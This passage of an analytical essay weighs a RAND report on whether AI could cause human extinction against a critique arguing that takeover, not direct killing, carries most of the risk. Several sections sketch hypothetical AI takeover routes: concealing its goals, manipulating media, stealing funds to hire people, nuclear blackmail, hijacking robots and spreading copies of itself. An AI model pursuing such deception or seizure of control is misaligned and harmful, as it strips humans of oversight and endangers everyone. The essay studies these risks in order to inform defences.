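- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer calls each of the scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out, but he doesn't rule out extinction. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four of these, perhaps without meaning to.

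The list is slightly too strict in requiring that the AI have extinction as its objective. The report argues that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right. But an AI could also cause extinction as a side effect it foresaw and didn't care about, as in the overheating machine economy described earlier.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after RAND published the report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argued that it had set too high a bar by assessing whether AI could cause extinction rather than whether it could take control, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They disable enough of their opponents' forces and show enough strength to make resistance look pointless.

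The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants. The country then surrendered. The Observatory accepts that one could accuse the Dutch of not fighting very bravely, but says there are plenty of other examples.

Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. Defenders of the reply add that it could set one part of the population against another, or have a few people build weapons for an invented reason. In RAND's scenarios, the AI has limited time because it has to finish before people stop it or its power fails, but an AI that nobody could remove from control would not have this deadline.

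The Observatory thinks an AI could take control without relying on force alone. It cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could trap people behind illusions they can't see through. An AI might manipulate the media so well that nobody resisted, or steal money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people to do whatever it needed.

It also questions why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, diseases and greenhouse gases. It argues that the RAND team tried to predict the choices of something far cleverer than itself, which isn't a reliable way to reach a reassuring conclusion. It acknowledges that its own scenarios are speculative and that calculation can't do much to prove or disprove them. But it argues that the team left out so much of the case for danger that RAND's main conclusion is "vastly overconfident", and it calls for RAND to redo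 the work.

The Observatory finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's summary. The report treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and says that various human groups could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. The Observatory also approves of the report's focus on what AI could do rather than what it would want. An AI able to take control is dangerous whether the harmful goal is its own or its user's. Experts describe the same two broad dangers in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

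One of its complaints is that the pathogen scenario assumes an AI would need capable robots, when it could simply hire or persuade people. This is only half fair, because the RAND report does allow for human helpers. The scenario requires robots for the stage after most of those helpers have died.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer argues that shutting down AI development makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research. The Observatory describes this as "wait and see", which understates his proposals. But Vermeer's argument against a shutdown is also weak, since someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still accept a ten-year delay to make a catastrophe less likely.

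RAND's team could answer the main objection by saying that it studied extinction, not conquest. I think that answer isn't enough, because an AI taking control now and killing people later is also an extinction scenario, and the report's own question covers it.

### Would people surrender to an AI?

DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022) reports that the 1,150 deaths cover all the bombing of Rotterdam that May. The raid of 14 May, just before the surrender, killed 711. Using that number lowers the ratio from 0.013% to 0.008%, which is too small a change to affect the argument.

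It matters much more that German troops were already fighting inside the country. According to Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam*, the Germans also threatened to bomb Utrecht, The Hague, Haarlem and Amsterdam. The Dutch commander decided to surrender the same day, but the surrender did not include the province of Zeeland, which fought on for a few days with French help.

Over the following year, German bombs killed more than 40,000 British civilians, a share of the population several times higher than in the Netherlands. Britain didn't surrender, and Germany had no army there to force it to. Killing 0.01% of a population therefore isn't always enough to make the rest obey. It was enough in the Netherlands because an army was ready to take advantage of the deaths.

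An AI would start without an army, but it might get one by taking over machines that people had built. RAND warns elsewhere that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. For now, most new robots are vacuum cleaners or drones. Drones are more worrying, but they can't guard a ministry for long or make its staff come to work.

An AI could use nuclear weapons as a threat instead. Twelve thousand warheads may be too few to kill everyone, but they are more than enough to hold the world's large cities hostage. The nuclear scenario is therefore much stronger as a route to control than as a route to extinction, where it looked the weakest of the three. But governments might doubt that the AI would carry out the threat, because destroying the cities would also destroy much of the industry that keeps it running.

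People also surrender because they expect to be safer afterwards. The Dutch commander could hope that surrendering would save Amsterdam. Nobody would have that reason to surrender to an AI known to want everyone dead, so the AI would have to hide its goal, as Cortés hid his from the Tlaxcalans.

The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender itself does. During it, the Germans and their collaborators murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, nearly 90 times as many people as the bombing of Rotterdam had killed. Control of the country let them register, arrest and deport people who could no longer defend themselves. But they needed a great many people to do this. An AI could use one group of people to kill another, but it couldn't rely on the last group to kill itself, so it would need machines for that.

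The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting Germany. An AI that controlled every country would face no outside army, though it could still face rebellions, breakdowns and rival AIs. The Observatory's claim about unlimited time depends on the AI keeping control, which taking control doesn't guarantee. Still, it could be very hard for people to regain control. Vox reports on later work by Vermeer about stopping an AI that has copied itself widely, which might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

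If an AI did keep control, it might not have to kill anyone. Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* quotes an expert who suggests that people could lose control of the world without noticing and then dwindle in number. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8.2 billion people would fall to about 8,000 after 20 generations, or roughly 600 years. The AI would not need to hunt down any community, and there would be no single disaster for people to react to.

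### Methods that nobody has listed

History supports the Observatory's objection about unknown methods. In 1900, experts listing the possible causes of human extinction would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and there is no reason to think today's list is complete.

Taken on its own, though, the objection could be used to dismiss any study, because however many methods RAND rejected, a critic could say that a cleverer mind would find another. One reader of the reply asked for at least one example of such a method. That is a reasonable request, but an AI's opponents can sometimes be right to expect defeat without knowing how it will happen. A club player facing a chess engine that starts without one of its knights can't say which moves will beat her, but she can still expect to lose because the engine has beaten many players like her.

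Nobody has a record like that for AI and extinction, but researchers could collect one for smaller goals. Before a test, they could ask security specialists to list every way an agent might get out of a closed computer system, then count how many of the routes agents actually used were on the list. If specialists regularly missed most of them, the appeal to unknown methods would deserve more weight, at least for computers, though less for chemical plants, where an agent can't try out ideas nearly as quickly.

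Unknown methods can also run into familiar limits. Nobody in 1900 could have described an atomic bomb, but building one still took scarce materials and the vast workforce of the Manhattan Project. This makes RAND's list of four requirements useful, because it covers what an AI would need to use a weapon more than which weapon it would choose. However, the team drew the list from only three scenarios, and control followed by slow decline doesn't seem to require an objective of extinction.

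RAND's hypothesis is similarly hard to test. Only a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat would refute it, and it is hard to see how anybody could prove that in advance. The team found one scenario that it called a true extinction threat, but Vermeer still summarised the result as reassuring. A better hypothesis would have specified how likely a scenario had to be to count.

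### Mass death, loss of control and extinction

AI taking control, mass death and human extinction have different requirements, and each could happen without the other two, except that extinction includes mass death. Part of the dispute comes from treating them as points on one scale, with extinction at the far end.

| Outcome | What an AI would need | What would most likely stop it |
|---|---|---|
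| Mass death | Access to one sufficiently destructive weapon or system | Guards, safeguards and lack of access |
| Loss of control | Enough force, influence or indispensability that nobody can overrule it | People who refuse, report it or switch it off in time |
| Extinction | A way to reach every isolated group, or lasting control | Dispersed survivors and its own need for maintenance |

An AI that wanted only to kill could ignore the aftermath, including its own destruction. An AI that wanted control would have to keep enough of the economy working, so killing most people would usually set it back. To cause extinction directly, an AI would need great destructive power and a way to keep operating in the ruins, which is why RAND found the task so hard.

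The chance of extinction is roughly

D + C × E,

where D is the chance that an AI kills everyone directly, C is the chance that it takes control first, and E is the chance that extinction follows if it does. Suppose D is 0.1%, C is 5% and E is 20%. The total is then 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from taking control. RAND's report is mostly about D, so it could be right about all three scenarios and still miss most of the risk.

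These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of C. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus even on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. E is no easier to estimate, because an AI in charge might have no reason to harm people, or might find them useful for a long time.

Vermeer has since worked on loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to AI that had taken over robots, drones, and water and power supplies. They wanted governments to prepare for such a crisis with tougher infrastructure, faster analysis of cyberattacks and a detailed plan.

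Defences of this kind would lower C whoever was behind the attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, they would also be protected from a rogue state or company that used one to seize power. These defences would help much less if the owners of power stations had already put the AI in charge of running the stations.
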